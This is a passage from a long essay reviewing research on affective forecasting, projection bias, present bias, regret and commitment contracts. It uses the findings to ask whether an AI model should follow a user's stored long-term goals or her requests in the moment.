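The MIDUS life satisfaction ratings come close to the test Jarrett wanted, because participants predicted how they would rate their lives in ten years and then rated them again about nine years later. Two teams analysed these ratings and reached opposite conclusions.

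Harris and Busseri found that people expected more change than occurred. In the second round, participants predicted an average rating of 8.20, but in the third round they gave an average of 7.94, slightly below where they had started. Of those under 50, 56% had been too optimistic and 15% too pessimistic. Of those aged 60 and over, 28% had been too optimistic and 40% too pessimistic.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* that average life satisfaction can stay nearly the same while each person's rises and falls. They measured the size of each person's change, ignoring its direction, and found that it was larger than people had predicted. The gap was clearest from the early forties to the early seventies.

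*Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) reports a comparable analysis of its own sample, with the same result. People's ratings changed by 0.97 points on average, compared with the 0.82 they had predicted. But only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% had expected the right amount and 26% too much. When the researchers took into account whether ratings rose or fell, people had expected their lives to improve by 0.26 points more than they did.

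These results are compatible, as ten invented people show:

| Number of people | Predicted change | Actual change | Amount of change they expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −2 | Too little |
| 1 | 0 | +2 | Too little |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | Right |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | Too much |

These ten people changed by 0.8 points on average but had predicted only 0.5, which supports Quoidbach and colleagues. Only three of them expected too little change, but the average prediction was still too low because those three were each wrong by two points, while the people who expected too much were each wrong by one. The group also expected an average gain of half a point but gained nothing, because increases and decreases cancelled out. The small number of people who expected too little change and the lack of an average gain both support Harris and Busseri.

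The analysis by Quoidbach and colleagues is more relevant to stored goals because it measures how much people change, and that amount affects whether a statement made today will still be accurate in ten years. The direction of change matters for judging whether people are too hopeful about their future.

But their result is small and may partly be an artefact. Someone whose satisfaction has not changed may still answer 8 in one round and 7 in the next, which counts as a change of one point. The change she predicts contains less of this random error because she rates her present and future satisfaction in the same questionnaire. Harris and Busseri also found that most people who expected too little change had predicted none at all, which is a sensible best guess for someone who thinks her life could get either better or worse.

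### Beliefs about how much people change in general

Harris and Busseri called for similar studies of other characteristics and suggested that people may think life satisfaction is easier to change than character. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, July 2026) supports that suggestion, although its questions were about people in general. In the study, 887 American adults estimated how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. They expected the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) to change less than health, income, social life, or feelings such as loneliness and self-esteem.

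The researchers then estimated the actual changes from surveys that followed 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Over those 75 years, average extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations and conscientiousness rises by 0.48. Life satisfaction falls by 0.51, so it changes about as much as personality does. Compared with the other characteristics, people underestimated the change in all five personality traits. They overestimated it for most measures of well-being and self-image.

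Participants rated the amount of change directly, so they did not have to guess its direction, and the comparison did not depend on memory. However, their ratings ran from 0 to 11 and can't be converted into standard deviations, so the study shows which characteristics people think are relatively fixed but can't show that they expect too little change overall. Wright and colleagues also cite evidence that people expect more change in others than in themselves. Participants did not rate life goals, and it is hard to know whether people think of these as part of their character or as something that comes and goes.

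### Projection bias

People can know which way their tastes will change and still underestimate how far. Economists call this *projection bias*, which means predicting future tastes as if they will stay closer to present tastes than they do. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, express it as a weighted average, where *utility* means how much a person gets out of something:

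predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility under future tastes + a × utility under present tastes

The number a ranges from 0, where a person predicts her future tastes correctly, to 1, where she assumes they will not change at all.

Their clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some would receive it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, and others straight after lunch. Each worker also made the choice at one of those two times. The figures show how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a chocolate bar.

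| | Will be hungry when the snack arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People who were full both times chose an unhealthy snack 26% of the time, which suggests what people want when they are full. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full should therefore also have chosen one 26% of the time, but 42% did. They knew that they would want it less and underestimated how much less. Applying the formula to these percentages gives a rough value for a:

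42 = (1 − a) × 26 + a × 78, so a ≈ 0.31

The same calculation gives about 0.42 for people who were full when they chose for an afternoon when they would be hungry. The best-guess objection is weak here, because office workers know from experience that they get hungry in the late afternoon.

Suppose the novelist's a is 0.4. The numbers below are invented and show how much she gets out of two kinds of weekend, from 0 to 10.

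| Weekend | Under her present tastes | Under her tastes at forty | What she predicts for forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 9 | 4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0 |
| Time with family | 3 | 7 | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4 |

She correctly expects family to become more important to her and writing less so, but she predicts that she will still slightly prefer to write. In fact, she will prefer her family by three points. With these numbers, she picks the wrong weekend whenever a is above one third. If an assistant asked whether she had considered that her priorities might change, she would truthfully say yes.

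The snack experiment involved a one-week delay and a change of state that happens daily, so its values of a may not apply to changes over ten years. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite evidence about lasting changes. For example, non-patients expected life on dialysis to have a quality of 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. But this is the same kind of evidence as for impact bias, and some of the same doubts apply.

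Projection bias also applies to passing moods. Loewenstein and colleagues show that it leads people to buy too many durable goods if they have several chances to buy and can't easily undo a purchase. Someone who loves the idea of a boat one day expects to go on loving it, so one such day is enough for her to buy one. In the same way, an assistant that saves every ambition its user mentions could end up with goals from her most enthusiastic days if she rarely deletes any.

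### How stable life goals are

Researchers measure the stability of goals in two ways. *Rank-order stability* is the correlation between people's relative standing at two times. *Mean-level change* is the rise or fall in the group's average. If everyone came to care exactly one point less about money, rank-order stability would be perfect even though everyone had changed. If half the group came to care more and the other half less, the average might stay the same while people's relative positions changed a great deal.

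*Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife* (Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues, 2020) uses data from a study that began in 1992 with 508 first-year students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students rated the importance of about two dozen life goals from 1 to 5, and 251 of them did so again at around forty. The researchers grouped the goals into seven domains, including aesthetic goals. One of the aesthetic goals is "Write good fiction and prose", which is very close to the novelist's ambition.

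| Domain | Rank-order stability, age 18 to 40 | Mean-level change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 0.63 | −0.19 |
| Family and relationships | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Aesthetic | 0.57 | −0.38 |
| Political | 0.46 | −0.40 |
| Social (helping others) | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| Hedonistic (fun and excitement) | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| Economic | 0.36 | −0.16 |

The average stability of goals was 0.49, slightly below the 0.55 for personality traits. Every domain became less important to people, and they mostly did not replace the goals they cared less about with others. Atherton and colleagues suggest that people narrow their goals as they get older because they have reached some, given up on others or found that two of them conflict.

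### What a correlation predicts for one person

Rank-order stability gives a simple forecast. If a person's goal is z standard deviations above the group's average now, and the correlation over the period is r, then

expected later standing = r × z

A student whose aesthetic goals are 1.5 standard deviations above average at 18 is in roughly the top 7%. With r = 0.57, her expected standing at 40 is 0.57 × 1.5 ≈ 0.86 standard deviations above average, or about the top 20%. For an equally strong economic goal, with r = 0.36, her expected standing is 0.36 × 1.5 = 0.54, or about the top 30%.

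This is an average, and individual students vary widely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 85% of students who start at 1.5 on aesthetic goals will still be above average at forty, but only about 22% will be at 1.5 or higher. Students who start well below average tend to move up towards it, so some of the keenest writers at forty had little interest in writing at 18.

The average for aesthetic goals also fell, by 0.38 standard deviations. At forty, the student would therefore be only about 0.86 − 0.38 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations above the average 18-year-old, a third of her original lead. Even this estimate is slightly too high, because Atherton and colleagues corrected their correlations for measurement error, while an assistant would have only her actual rating, which may have been unusually high that day.

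The stability of people's goals falls quickly at first and then much more slowly. It averaged 0.63 over the four years of college. After 22 years it was 0.49, but it would have been about 0.08 if it had kept falling at the college rate. An assistant shouldn't treat a goal stated ten years ago as worthless just because the user's goals shifted noticeably in the first few years.

Atherton and colleagues cite earlier results from the same students, whose goals correlated at 0.70 to 0.89 from one year of college to the next. Another team found correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 over two years. Those are hardly higher than the Berkeley figures for 22 years, so the results probably depend a lot on which questionnaire researchers use and how they handle measurement error.

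### Values and ideal partners

Broad values also keep changing in adulthood. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 1,209 German peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years, and 19,566 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel over 26 years. All the values they measured changed up to age forty. Concern for others and *conservation* (values such as security and tradition) became more important with age, while success and power became less important.

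The panel measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership, so the rise may mainly mean that people in their twenties and thirties came to care more about family. In Berkeley, the importance of family goals fell slightly over a similar period, so even the direction of change can depend on the country or the questions.

The ideals of the Berlin speed-daters had an average rank-order stability of 0.42 over 13 years. It was 0.54 among people who had no children and didn't plan to have any, and 0.32 among those who had become parents or intended to. This suggests that an assistant should ask about old goals again after a major life change, even if only a year has passed, though the study can't show that children caused the difference.

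Driebe and colleagues also compared each person's whole pattern of ideals at the two times and found a much higher correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation comes from ideals that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting an honest partner. Without that shared part, the correlation was 0.53.

### What these figures leave out about one goal

A person's score can stay the same even when their goal changes. The aesthetic domain also includes music, art and the performing arts, so a student who gave up fiction for the cello could have the same score at forty. An assistant still protecting her writing time would be serving a goal she no longer had. A score can also fall because someone has achieved the goal, since a person who has published three novels may no longer consider writing one important.

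Rank-order stability also compares people with one another, while an assistant has to compare one person's goals with each other. If the novelist comes to care less about everything, she may rate her book a point lower and still rank it first among her goals. A lower rating also doesn't necessarily mean less effort. Atherton and colleagues point out that people can rate any number of goals as important, but have limited time to pursue them.

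The Berkeley figures start at age 18 and come from graduates of one selective university, about half of whom dropped out of the study. The novelist is in her thirties and wants to know about the next few years, when her goals may well be more stable. If her goal changes, that alone doesn't make the original goal a mistake. Whether her younger or older self should decide is a separate question.

Atherton and colleagues measured what the students wanted at 18 and at 40, and their results show that life goals change a good deal. The researchers did not measure what the students had expected to want, so the results do not show whether the students anticipated the changes.

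## How reliable requests made in the moment are

Even if the novelist's goal may be out of date, an assistant can have good reason to follow it if her requests are worse evidence of what she wants. Requests should be judged by the same standards as goals, which are how she feels later, whether she later approves, and what she goes on to choose. People often depart from their plans when something pleasant is immediately available. But many requests that conflict with a goal don't involve this kind of temptation, and research on regret provides little evidence that people usually wish they had been more disciplined.

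### Present bias

People plan to do something worthwhile but unpleasant, then put it off when the time comes. Economists describe this with two numbers, beta (β) and delta (δ):

value now = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is a person's benefits minus costs in the present period, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the same for later periods. The term δ is an ordinary discount for waiting, which grows with each period. The term β is an extra discount on everything after the present period. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias, and the bias gets stronger as β falls.

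Suppose a Saturday of writing costs the novelist 8 in effort and missed fun, and later brings her 10. Her β is 0.7, and δ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. On Wednesday the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so β shrinks both of them. On Saturday it shrinks only the benefit:

Wednesday: 0.7 × (−8 + 10) = 1.4, so she plans to write

Saturday: −8 + 0.7 × 10 = −1, so she asks her assistant to cancel

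On the day, she will write only if the benefit is more than 8 / 0.7 ≈ 11.4. She plans a session only if the benefit is more than 8, so she abandons her plan only when the benefit is between 8 and 11.4. Present bias is therefore most dangerous to goals whose benefits only moderately exceed the effort they take.

Present bias has little to do with her request for the climbing course. When she asks one evening to clear weekends that start next month, the climbing and the writing both lie in the future, so β doesn't affect which she prefers. Apart from the small immediate pleasure of booking something, her request is as much a plan as the novel is. Present bias would affect a request at nine on Saturday morning to cancel that day's writing.

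Researchers use the same contrast to measure β. Participants in *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other* chose between €160 in a week and a smaller sum immediately, then between €160 in two weeks and a smaller sum in one week. Anyone who is more impatient in the first set of choices than in the second is present-biased. Studies that use money disagree about present bias. *Association between time preference, present-bias and physical activity* reports a clear bias, while *Growth mindset, delayed gratification, and learning outcome*, a survey in disadvantaged Indonesian schools, puts β between 1.04 and 1.10, which means no present bias. The method probably explains some of the disagreement, and people also don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. The 0.7 in the example is only an illustration.

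Even if the novelist's β is below 1, either choice could be the mistake. She thinks the session worthwhile on every day except the one when she has to write, which favours Wednesday's plan. But she may judge the effort better when she is about to make it, which favours Saturday's request. If the effort really is 11, the plan was wrong and cancelling is right. Whichever choice is the mistake, her assistant sees the same plan on Wednesday and the same cancellation on Saturday.

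### Hot and cold states

On Wednesday, she could misjudge the difficulty because she is rested and can't imagine being tired. Psychologists call this a *hot-cold empathy gap*, which is projection bias about a passing bodily or emotional state. "Hot" states include hunger, fear, sexual arousal and fatigue. People who have just eaten a huge dinner say they will skip breakfast, then eat it as usual. In an experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the questions were much more likely to take the chocolate, apparently because they underestimated how curious they would become.

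People in a hot state, such as hunger, can also misjudge what they will want in a cold one, as the hungry office workers did when they chose snacks for a time when they would be full. But misjudgment is not always the problem, because people in a hot state often act against their own interests with full knowledge that they are doing so, as Loewenstein (1996) points out in *Out of Control*.

Requests made in a temporary state, such as exhaustion or disappointment, are less reliable the longer their consequences last. If the novelist is exhausted and asks to skip this evening's writing, the assistant can rely on the request because she will still be exhausted this evening. If a publisher turns her down and she asks at midnight to delete every writing session for the next year, her disappointment may pass within a week. A long-term goal can also reflect a temporary state, if the assistant saved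 it on one of her most enthusiastic days.

### Choosing for later and choosing for now

The snack experiment that produced the estimates of projection bias also compared plans directly with requests made in the moment. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week. When the researchers returned at the promised time, they told people to take whatever they liked, without mentioning the earlier choice.

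| State when choosing ahead, and a week later | Chose fruit in advance | Of these, took an unhealthy snack on the day | Of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack, took fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, then hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Full, then hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry, then full | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| Full, then full | 74% | 62% | 8% |

Overall, about half the employees chose fruit for the following week, but only about one in six took it on the day. An empathy gap can't explain all of this, because people who were full both times could judge their later appetite from their present one, and most of those who had chosen fruit still switched. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that these people knew what they would want later and hoped to impose restraint on their future selves that they weren't willing to exercise in the present. They compare these people with smokers who promise to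 quit after one last cigarette.

On this reading, an advance choice is more like a stated goal than a forecast. It expresses what someone would like herself to do, and she may give up nothing by saying it. Some employees may also have said fruit to make a better impression on a stranger. The plans still had some influence, since many people felt they ought to take the snack they had chosen, and the researchers had to remind them that they were free to change.

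A later Dutch study also found that people mostly switch towards the treat, but a smaller share switched than in the earlier study, where most people did. It offered 585 office employees an apple, a banana, a candy bar or a molasses waffle, and about half said they would take fruit. According to Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008), 27% of those who had chosen fruit switched when the snacks arrived a week later, while over 90% of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack kept to it.

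Films are closer to the novelist's case, because people choose highbrow ones partly for the kind of person they want to be. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) let people choose real films either all at once, so that they would watch most of them later, or one at a time. People picked more highbrow films when choosing all at once, and a second experiment with two kinds of lottery ticket gave a similar result. But as the researchers had predicted, people who pick several things together also look for variety, so some may have added a serious film just for a change. The experiments can't settle which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want, a question the paper raises at the end.

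Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same effect among 4,474 customers of an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers put films on a list, received up to three at a time and kept them as long as they liked. Other people rated a sample of films on how much someone *should* watch them and how much they would *want* to, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate scores for the whole catalogue. Customers kept the worthier films slightly longer. On average, the same customer would keep a wartime documentary about 1.5 days longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

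The researchers also counted how often customers returned two films in the opposite order from the one in which they had rented them. This happened in 13.3% of cases when customers had rented the worthier film first and in 11.3% when they had rented it second. So about 11 of every 13 reversals in the first group would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because a friend came round or the customer was in the mood for something else. Milkman and colleagues call their estimate conservative because some customers had already sent the first film back when the second arrived, but that lowers both percentages and should hardly affect their ratio. The tendency to put off worthy films also shrank as customers gained experience.

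If plans for a novel are like plans for films, an assistant that treated every departure from a plan as weakness would usually be wrong. In the snack experiments, however, the treat explains most of the switching, perhaps because people choose with the chocolate in front of them, while a DVD customer picks from a shelf at home with a whole evening ahead.

### What people come to regret

People who defend long-term goals often appeal to later endorsement, saying that someone who gives in to the moment will regret it. In 1994 Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, what they most regretted doing and most regretted not doing, both in the past week and in their whole lives. Looking back on the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but 84% regretted the failure to act more when looking back on their whole lives.

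Larger studies have weakened this result. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) used 2,600 cards on which visitors to a Chicago science museum wrote about regrets from either the last few days or their whole lives. Of those who wrote about recent days, 58% regretted an action more than a failure to act, compared with 51% of those who wrote about their whole lives. The balance shifted towards inaction over the longer period, but inaction no longer had the large majority found earlier. Richardson and Gilovich call this a partial replication and suspect that many visitors were too young to have old regrets.

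Yeung (2021), in *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, repeated four of the original studies with 988 people online. Three showed the original pattern, but with smaller effects. The fourth, which the museum also repeated, showed no reliable difference over either period.

Lasting regret about inaction would also be poor evidence that acting was the better choice. Richardson and Gilovich report that people exaggerate the good things that would have happened if they had acted, and that the worries that held them back seem less convincing with time. Those worries may have been justified. Researchers have also disputed how much such regrets hurt. In Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman's *Varieties of regret*, Kahneman argues that they are mostly wistful and not very troubling.

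Whether the novelist climbs or writes, she does one thing and fails to do the other, so the difference between action and inaction does not match the difference between requests and goals.

*The ideal road not taken* (Davidai and Gilovich, 2018) seems to offer more support for long-term goals. In six studies, it compared regrets about the ideal self, the person someone hoped to become, with regrets about the ought self, the person duty required. According to *Woulda, coulda, shoulda* (Kelley, 2018), 72% of the regrets people reported concerned their ideals, and 76% of participants named a regret about an ideal when asked for their biggest one. Davidai and Gilovich attribute this partly to people soon trying to put a neglected duty right but being slower to act on a neglected hope.

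No independent team seems to have repeated these studies, which also compare ideals with duties rather than with passing wishes. As Gilovich says, ideals such as being a good parent have no clear end point, so almost everyone falls short of them. People could therefore report many regrets about ideals even if pursuing those ideals harder would have made their lives worse.

Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, argue that many people are too farsighted and come to regret having resisted temptation, which favours requests made in the moment. In one study, they asked 63 airport travellers and park visitors to recall a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. They randomly assigned each person to recall choosing work or choosing pleasure, either in the previous week or at least five years earlier. The figures show average regret on a scale from 1 to 7.

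| | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Chose work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Guilt about having chosen pleasure was weaker for older choices, while the feeling of having missed out was stronger. In another study, 69 students looked back on a winter break. Those who thought about last week's break mainly wished they had worked, studied or saved more, while those who thought about the previous year's mainly wished they had enjoyed themselves more. Twenty-four alumni looking back 40 years regretted their restraint even more.

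Each figure in the table comes from only about 16 people, and Kivetz and Keinan did not follow anyone over time. People who remember choosing work five years ago may remember it because they missed something unusually important, such as a wedding, and may have forgotten ordinary evenings at the office. *Consumption Threshold at Which Virtue Products Become Vice Products* (Ruiz-Conde, Mas-Ruiz and Parreño-Selva, 2021) is the closest thing to a replication. It adapted one of the experiments to alcoholic and non-alcoholic beer and found that time affected expected regret in the opposite direction, but this is of limited help because the Spanish students in the study did not regard beer as a vice.

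Of these comparisons, the choice between work and pleasure is the most similar to the choice between a long-term goal and a request made in the moment, because both set a later benefit against an immediate one. But work can also conflict with a person's stated goals. If the novelist works late every evening at an accounting job, she gives up the novel as well as the climbing, and at sixty she may regret both. The findings on ideals and on pleasure would then be consistent, since in each case duties kept her from something she wanted. No researcher in these studies recorded a person's goal, waited for a conflicting request, and asked years later which she wished had prevailed. The studies still give a reason for assistants not to equate a person's long-term interest with more work.

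Asking a user to imagine her future regret doesn't settle whether an assistant should follow her request or her long-term goal. Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009) describes an experiment in which people chose between five dollars and a box of chocolate truffles. Those prompted to think about the distant future chose the truffles more often. In Keinan and Kivetz's *Remedying Hyperopia*, thinking about long-term regret led shoppers to buy more pleasurable things and fewer practical ones. An assistant that asks "How will you feel about this tomorrow?" may therefore get a different answer from one that asks about ten years from now, and whoever writes the question can use this framing effect to favour either the request or the goal.

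### What a person knows when she makes a request

When the novelist asks for her weekends back, she knows things she didn't know three years ago, when her assistant stored her goal. She knows how this month is going, and she may also know that her father is ill, that her back hurts after an hour at the desk, or that the publisher she had in mind has closed.

After 60 Saturdays, she also knows what writing a novel is like. When she named the goal, she had to guess what it would take and how she would feel. If she finds the work lonely and dull, she could not have learned that from careful questioning at the start. But her information is lopsided, because she has done much of the work and does not yet have the finished book, so the middle of a long project can be a bad time to judge it.

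Fatigue makes a writing session harder, which is a good reason to skip it that night. It can also make the whole project look hopeless, a judgment that may seem wrong a few days later. When someone says "I'm too tired to write", they are reliable about how hard it would be to write that night, but any conclusion they draw about the project's prospects is doubtful.

### Telling a lapse from a change of mind

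A request that conflicts with a goal is a *lapse* if the person still wants the goal, on balance, and would rather have kept to it. It is a *change of mind* if the person has come to want the goal less. It can also be a reasonable exception. For example, someone who works on her novel on Saturdays might skip one for a friend's wedding without regretting it or giving up the novel. An assistant can't directly observe which of these a request is, but it can look for signs.

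How soon a request takes effect is the most useful sign of whether it comes from present bias. Present bias can explain a request to cancel this morning's session, but it can hardly explain a request to change the plan for next spring. The sign is imperfect because people also get new information at the last minute.

Another clue to a request's reliability is whether it offers an easy reward. In the snack experiments, people rarely gave up a treat for fruit. If the novelist wants to go climbing at six on a January morning instead of writing in a warm room, temptation is probably not the reason.

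Repeated requests tell the assistant more than a single one only if it notices when they are made. With a β of 0.7, the novelist will cancel every Saturday and still plan to write every Wednesday, so a year of cancellations is consistent with one repeated lapse. If she no longer plans to write on Wednesdays either, it is more likely that she has changed her mind, but she may still want to write and have stopped believing her own plans. People who expect to lapse sometimes ask for help in advance, such as a commitment contract that penalises them for quitting, and such a request is fairly good evidence that the goal still matters to them.

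A user's state of mind is a weaker sign of whether her request is reliable. A request she repeats after a night's sleep deserves more trust than one she makes in anger, but being calm or well fed doesn't rule out a lapse. Among employees who had chosen fruit for a time when they would be full, more than 60% took an unhealthy snack when that time came, even though they were full. The reasons she gives are also weak evidence. A specific new fact, such as an illness, supports a change of mind or an exception, but people in choice-blindness experiments have given confident reasons for choices they never made.

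Regret afterwards is a limited guide to whether a request made in the moment was a mistake. In *The Experience of Succeeding and Failing at Self-Control*, people who described failing to hold back an impulse mentioned guilt in 16% of cases and regret in 15%. They may have felt more than they mentioned, but an assistant also learns only what people mention. Chun, Park and Thomas (2019), in *Cold Anticipated Regret versus Hot Experienced Regret*, found that people regret unhealthy food less straight after eating it than they had expected to, and less than they do later. So if an assistant asks a user, on the evening she skips her writing, whether she is glad she did, she will be more likely to say yes than if it asks later.

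A sign is only as good as the difference in how often it accompanies lapses and other requests. Suppose 30% of the requests that conflict with a goal are lapses, and that 80% of lapses come at the last minute, compared with 40% of the other requests. These numbers are invented. The chance that a last-minute request is a lapse is then

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

So when a sign is twice as common among lapses as among other conflicting requests, an assistant that sees it and calls the request a lapse is still more likely to be wrong than right. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance of a lapse to about 63%. None of these studies measured such rates for life goals, and the share of conflicting requests that are lapses matters most. If that share is only one in ten, both signs together bring the chance to about 31%.

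## What happened when earlier or ideal wishes were put first

An assistant that can't tell a lapse from a change of mind could prioritize what the person said earlier. Banks, gyms, psychiatric services and designers of news feeds have tried or considered versions of this. When researchers let people bind themselves to a plan, they save and exercise more on average, but many who accept then fail and incur the penalty. Seriously ill patients often change what they want from treatment, but most people with bipolar disorder in a British survey wanted their earlier wishes to override what they say when ill. Readers given the articles they would ideally want to read feel better off but enjoy them less.

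### A savings account that customers couldn't empty

In a *commitment contract*, a person restricts or penalizes some of her own later choices, for no benefit other than help in keeping to a plan. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested one with a rural bank in the Philippines (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006). Marketers visited 710 randomly chosen customers and offered them an account called SEED, which blocked withdrawals until the customer reached a date or an amount she had set herself. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one and required no deposits after the first. Of the 710 customers, 202 (28%) opened one, nearly half of them to save for a celebration such as Christmas.

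A year later, customers who were offered the account had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than customers the bank did not contact. That was about 81% of their initial savings, and the average includes everyone who declined the account. But half of the account holders made no deposits after the first.

Some of the gain may have come from the visit rather than the account. To check this, the marketers visited a third group and encouraged them to save, but didn't offer them SEED. Customers who got the offer saved an average of 288 pesos more than this group, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings by over a fifth. A few very large savers can't distort that measure, so the account itself probably helped.

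Customers also seemed content with what they had chosen. During the first year, 110 accounts reached their chosen date, and in 109 of them the customer left the money in for another round. Judged by customers' later choices, this favours the original plan, although leaving the money in takes no effort. Customers who set a target amount did worse. Only six of 62 reached it within the year, and the others could not withdraw their money except in an emergency.

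In a follow-up, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006), the same researchers found that after two and a half years the gain had fallen to 33% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Even among customers who had used the account heavily, most did not use it again after the first year. The researchers suggest that the bank might have had to help them set a new goal each time.

### What happened when customers had to keep paying in

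A SEED customer could open an account and then forget about it. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a stricter contract with another Philippine bank. Marketers helped people in low-income areas draw up a savings plan for an expense such as school fees or house repairs, then offered a random half of them an account that made the plan binding. Customers promised weekly or fortnightly deposits for three to six months and chose their own penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on the size of the goal. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned the rest.

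Of the 423 people who got this offer, 114 opened an account. By their goal dates, the 423 had saved an average of 429 pesos more than a comparison group, which had saved 27. John also offered other people an account with the same rules as SEED. It added about 33 pesos a month, almost the same as the original's 34, so SEED's average effect replicated well. Requiring deposits roughly tripled that effect.

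That average combines 51 customers who made every deposit with 63 (55%) who defaulted, 35 of whom stopped right after the opening deposit. Penalties took the entire balance of 31 customers. Most penalties were between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

People may default because they fall ill or lose a job, even if their plan was sound. John tested this explanation by looking at when savers defaulted. If random misfortune caused the defaults, about the same share of the remaining savers should drop out each week. Instead, 31% dropped out at the first opportunity and far fewer at any later point. Only about 2.8% of participants reported an emergency each week, much too few to explain the early dropouts.

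John favors the explanation that people misjudged how large a penalty they would need, since 80% chose the smallest one allowed. People whose choices about money showed present bias, but who said they felt little temptation, were especially likely to open an account and default. Those who showed the same bias and knew they were easily tempted tended to turn the offer down. But customers with little say over household money also defaulted more often, and some may have found that saving every week caused arguments at home. John also can't rule out that many customers were simply learning what regular saving involves.

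In either case, many customers changed their minds about the contract once they had tried it. When John invited them to sign up for a second round, 71% of the defaulters declined, compared with 35% of those who had finished.

John calculates that the successful customers could have covered every defaulter's penalty by paying 223 pesos each, about 8% of their average savings goal, and might still have been better off, but nobody reimbursed the defaulters. An assistant that held all its users to their goals could likewise produce a benefit on average while leaving the median user worse off.

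High failure rates are the norm in such programmes, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that supported the study and summarised John's review of earlier experiments. In those experiments, often more than half of the people who accepted a contract did not follow through. Only 34% of Philippine smokers who staked their savings on quitting passed a nicotine test six months later, and 20% of people who bet on losing weight won. Even so, the offer to the smokers raised the share who quit by three percentage points.

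### Gym members who signed up to exercise less

In *Who chooses commitment?* (2021), Carrera, Royer and colleagues found a reason to doubt that asking for help in keeping to a goal shows that the goal matters to the person asking. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Choosing the conditional payment could only lose them money, so they should want it only as a push to exercise. When the condition was 8 visits, 64% chose it, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

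The researchers also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only to people who came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. Some people may want to spend less time at the gym, but nobody can sensibly want to be held both to at least 12 visits and to fewer than 12. Yet nearly half of those who took a contract for more visits also took the one for fewer visits at the same threshold.

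People who accepted one contract were much more likely to accept the other, which would not be expected if they had chosen at random. About 31% of members took a contract for fewer visits. If that included nearly half of the 49% who had committed to 12 or more, it included only about one in seven of the rest. Carrera and colleagues conclude that some people tend to accept whatever contract they are offered, either because they misjudge its value or because they feel some pressure to say yes. They found that neither confusion between the two contracts nor inattention explained the result.

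The researchers randomly gave some people the 12-visit contract, regardless of what they had chosen. It led to 3.5 extra visits among people who had wanted it and 4.0 among people who hadn't, so wanting the contract did not predict a larger effect. About 35% of those who took up a contract missed their target and lost the $80.

Carrera and colleagues also told some gym members how often they had actually visited and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. These members became more realistic about how often they would go and took up fewer contracts to visit more. This fits John's finding that people who knew they were easily tempted avoided commitment contracts.

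To judge whether the contracts did more good than harm, the researchers built a model that treats people's long-run preferences as the correct ones. Even by this standard, people who took a contract lost an estimated $8 to $19 on average. The estimate depends on the model and on these particular contracts, which paid all or nothing. The researchers calculate that a small reward for every visit would have raised attendance just as much at a lower cost to society.

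### Whether ill people keep the same wishes

Gym members who break a contract to exercise lose some money but still decide for themselves whether to go. In medicine, an earlier wish can replace the later one. In an *advance directive*, a person states which treatments she would want if she became unable to decide, and doctors may consult it when she is unconscious or confused. This works well only if she would still want the same treatments.

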